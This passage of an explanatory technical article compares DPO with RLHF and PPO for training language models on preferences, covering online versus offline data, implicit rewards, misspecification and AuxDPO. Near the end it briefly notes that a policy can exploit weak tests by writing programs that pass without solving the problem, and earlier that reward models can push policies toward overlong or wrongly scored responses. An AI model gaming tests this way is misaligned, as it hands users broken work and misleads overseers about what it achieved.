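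The loss matters too. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with imitation of the better response in each pair, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. Timing may matter more for IPO and DPO because they also lower the probability of rejected responses, and the squeezing effect makes this most harmful when a response is already unlikely under the policy.

High-quality responses cannot replace responses from the policy being trained. Tang and colleagues generated a dataset with a policy that had finished online training and wrote much better responses than the starting model. Offline training on these pairs barely improved the starting model, and pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better. Kim and colleagues recommend adding better responses to the data and updating the data as the policy improves. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that the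 updating is essential.

Swamy and colleagues object that fresh responses add no information about what people prefer, because the reward model that labels them was trained on the same preference pairs as DPO. They also tested whether extra responses make the optimisation easier, and found that nearly tripling the number of online training examples by adding new prompts barely changed the win rate.

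This objection shows that the information must come from the original pairs, but the policy may still need fresh responses to use it. A reward model scores every response, including those that DPO never trains on, and sampling lets those scores influence the policy. Another experiment by Swamy and colleagues supports this. When the starting model wrote the offline pairs and GPT-4o labelled them, offline DPO roughly matched a round of online DPO from the same starting model. A further online round from the DPO-trained policy still helped.

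However, fresh data didn't remove every difference between DPO and PPO. In their programming experiments, Xu and colleagues ran iterative DPO on programs that the model had written and test cases had labelled, but it scored below the starting model at all three model sizes. They took correct solutions from the dataset whenever the model produced none, so some of the pairs were still off-policy.

### Explicit and implicit rewards

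Fresh responses are useful only if they can be scored accurately. In 2024, Lin, Seto and colleagues found that DPO's implicit reward is less accurate than an ordinary reward model on unfamiliar responses, as reported by Swamy and colleagues.

Swamy and colleagues examined why by training three kinds of scorer from the same checkpoint on the same data. One was an ordinary reward model, one used the sum of a policy's token log-probabilities, and one was DPO's implicit reward, which also subtracts the reference model's log-probability. The ordinary reward model was the most accurate on held-out pairs and the implicit reward the least. They then used each scorer to choose the best of $N$ new responses, and as $N$ grew, the scorers ranked in the same order. Since the implicit reward did worst even on held-out pairs, which resemble the training data, the unfamiliarity of new responses can't be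 the whole cause of its weakness.

However, a better reward model does not always produce a better policy. Ivison and colleagues trained their 13-billion-parameter reward model on a larger mixture of data, which raised its score on a benchmark for reward models from 61.0 to 79.8. The average score of the policy trained against it with PPO fell slightly, from 62.2 to 61.6. A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained only on UltraFeedback raised the policy's average to 62.8 and its grade-school mathematics score from 53 to 58, but other results hardly changed.

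Tang and colleagues likewise found little correlation between how accurately an offline policy ranked pairs and the quality of its responses. An explicit reward model probably helps because it can guide training on new responses. Beyond a certain point, improving its benchmark accuracy seems to add little.

### Judging and generating

DPO's policy and an ordinary reward model can have nearly identical networks, so it isn't obvious why one should judge responses better than the other. Swamy and colleagues argue that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. A reward model only has to learn to judge, and reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that the reward model scores highly, whereas DPO has to learn the policy directly from the preference pairs.

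An invented example with two-word responses shows the difference. The second word is either "good", with a reward of 1, or "bad", with a reward of 0. After first word A, the reference model writes "good" 90% of the time, and after first word B, 10% of the time. A reward model needs to learn only that "good" is better. The optimal policy must also favour A, because A usually leads to "good". At $\beta=1$ it multiplies the odds of A over B by

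$$\frac{0.9\,e^{1}+0.1}{0.1\,e^{1}+0.9} \approx 2.2.$$

This number depends on both the reward and the reference model's output probabilities. DPO has to learn it from the preference pairs, while reinforcement learning can estimate it by sampling.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove a version of this argument for two-token responses whose reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ preference pairs, the reward model's error can shrink in proportion to $k\log d/n$, whereas DPO's can shrink no faster than $d/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, DPO would need about 14 times as many pairs to reach the same error, ignoring constants. The reward model achieves this rate only with an estimator designed to find a few important features, which ordinary reward-model training does not use. Still, in experiments with GPT-2 Large,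 the explicit reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as Shi and colleagues reduced the training data from 9,000 pairs to 1,000.

If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is no easier than generating. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. In one, the model wrote two-word summaries, and online DPO improved on offline DPO by about a point at most. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary's wording follows that of a reference summary, and online DPO brought no improvement. A perfect judge of ROUGE-L would have to know the reference summary, and could then easily write the best response.

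Both results match the prediction, but they also have other explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them. A reward model without access to the reference summaries will also label fresh responses badly. Much smaller reward models chose among responses about as well as reward models the size of the policy, which is more direct evidence that judging summaries is easy.

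### A policy that cannot express the true reward

DPO can also go wrong when the policy is too limited to represent people's preferences. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* gives an example with three responses and one adjustable parameter, $\theta$. Raising $\theta$ makes response A more likely relative to C and B less likely by the same factor. B is the best response, but nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. DPO can only fit the preference for A over C by raising $\theta$, which also lowers the probability of B.

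Setting $\beta=1$ gives the following results. The RLHF column assumes that the reward model has learned all three rewards exactly.

| Response | True reward | Before training | After DPO | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 33% | 67% | 9% |
| B | 3 | 33% | 9% | 66% |
| C | 1 | 33% | 24% | 25% |
| Average reward | | 2.00 | 1.85 | 2.42 |

DPO makes the policy worse even though every response is in the data and the number of preferences is unlimited. The outcome depends on which pairs are compared most often, so DPO would lower $\theta$ and improve the policy if most comparisons were between A and B. RLHF moves $\theta$ in the right direction because it weights the rewards by how often the policy generates each response, rather than by how often annotators compared them.

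RLHF's advantage here depends on an accurate reward for B, which the reward model could easily get wrong with a finite dataset and few comparisons that include B. The model in the example is also much more restricted than a large language model, which can usually fit every training label and so doesn't have to sacrifice B to rank A above C. But a large language model still has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so the problem could reappear outside the training data.

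Experiments suggest that limited policy capacity accounts for part of the gap. When Shi and colleagues restricted the policy by freezing half of GPT-2 Large's layers, RLHF with an exact reward outperformed online DPO. When Tang and colleagues increased the policy from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, the gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly.

The misspecification paper proposes AuxDPO, which gives each response in the data an extra variable that can absorb part of the margin. A penalty discourages values that would change the direction in which RLHF first moves the policy. The paper reports training Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and testing it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects.

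| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% |
| IPO | 31.7% |
| DPO-Positive | 32.6% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% |

This is a large gain, but correcting misspecification may not be the reason for it. IPO and DPO-Positive also beat DPO by about 5 points, without adding extra variables. When a model has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, setting every extra variable to zero is usually the only way to avoid any penalty. AuxDPO's effect then comes from nonzero values, which the penalty discourages but does not prevent, and these may only weaken DPO's push on the policy.

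### When DPO does as well or better

A limited reward model can reverse which method performs better. Shi and colleagues work out which method gives the better policy with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, measuring quality by the true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the optimal policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
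| Policy cannot | RLHF at least as good | Either can be better |

If the reward model and the policy are both limited but can express exactly the same rewards, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can beat both. These results are consistent with the experiments in the 2023 paper that introduced DPO, where DPO beat PPO. Shi and colleagues point out that the reward model in those experiments started from GPT-2 Large and was relatively weak.

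In their experiments, they weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer, and online DPO then did better than RLHF. But their definition of online DPO assumes true preference labels for the policy's new responses. A developer who has to get those labels from the same weak reward model would lose much of this advantage.

Even a large reward model can learn the wrong feature. If length predicts the label, the model can learn to favour longer responses, just as DPO can. Reinforcement learning then searches for high-scoring responses and may find ones that are longer than any in the data. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points for every extra 100 words. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of a response that is 100 words longer, relative to an otherwise equally good shorter one, by $e^5$, or about 150.

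The KL penalty discourages such responses but doesn't rule them out. Xu and colleagues illustrate its protection with a response that the reference model never writes, so PPO can't learn to write it either. But real models give almost every response some probability. Suppose the reference model writes a good response 50% of the time and a bad one 0.1% of the time, and the reward model wrongly scores the bad one a point higher than the good one and everything else much lower. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal RLHF policy writes the bad response about 98% of the time.

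A reward model can be less reliable on fresh responses from the policy. In Tang and colleagues' online runs, the preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from that model's training data, which they suggest partly explains the eventual fall in win rate. Collecting new labels on the policy's current responses would address this more directly than optimising further against the old reward model.

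### DPO before reinforcement learning

Some developers use both methods in sequence. Olmo 3's training starts with imitation, continues with DPO and ends with reinforcement learning. This order fits reports by Olmo 3's developers and Curci and colleagues that DPO gives higher scores than imitation and a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

A better starting point is especially useful on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics with a known answer or code with tests. If all the sampled responses to a prompt fail, a method like GRPO, which compares them, gets no training signal from that prompt. With eight samples per prompt, a model that succeeds 1% of the time produces at least one correct response for 8% of prompts, while a model that succeeds 10% of the time produces at least one for 57%. DPO can provide some of this initial improvement without sampling during training.

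Checkable rewards also remove the need for a learned reward model, which can pick up a preference for length or style from the preference pairs. A policy can still exploit weak tests, for example by writing a program that passes them without solving the problem. For tasks with no automatic check, developers still need preference data, a judge or a reward model.

Another way to combine the methods is to add the missing KL penalty to DPO. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes HyPO, which applies the DPO loss to fixed pairs and measures the KL divergence on responses the policy generates during training. The penalty limits how far the policy can drift into responses outside the data, but doesn't provide information about which of those responses are good. According to Swamy and colleagues, adding such a penalty doesn't completely close the gap with online training.
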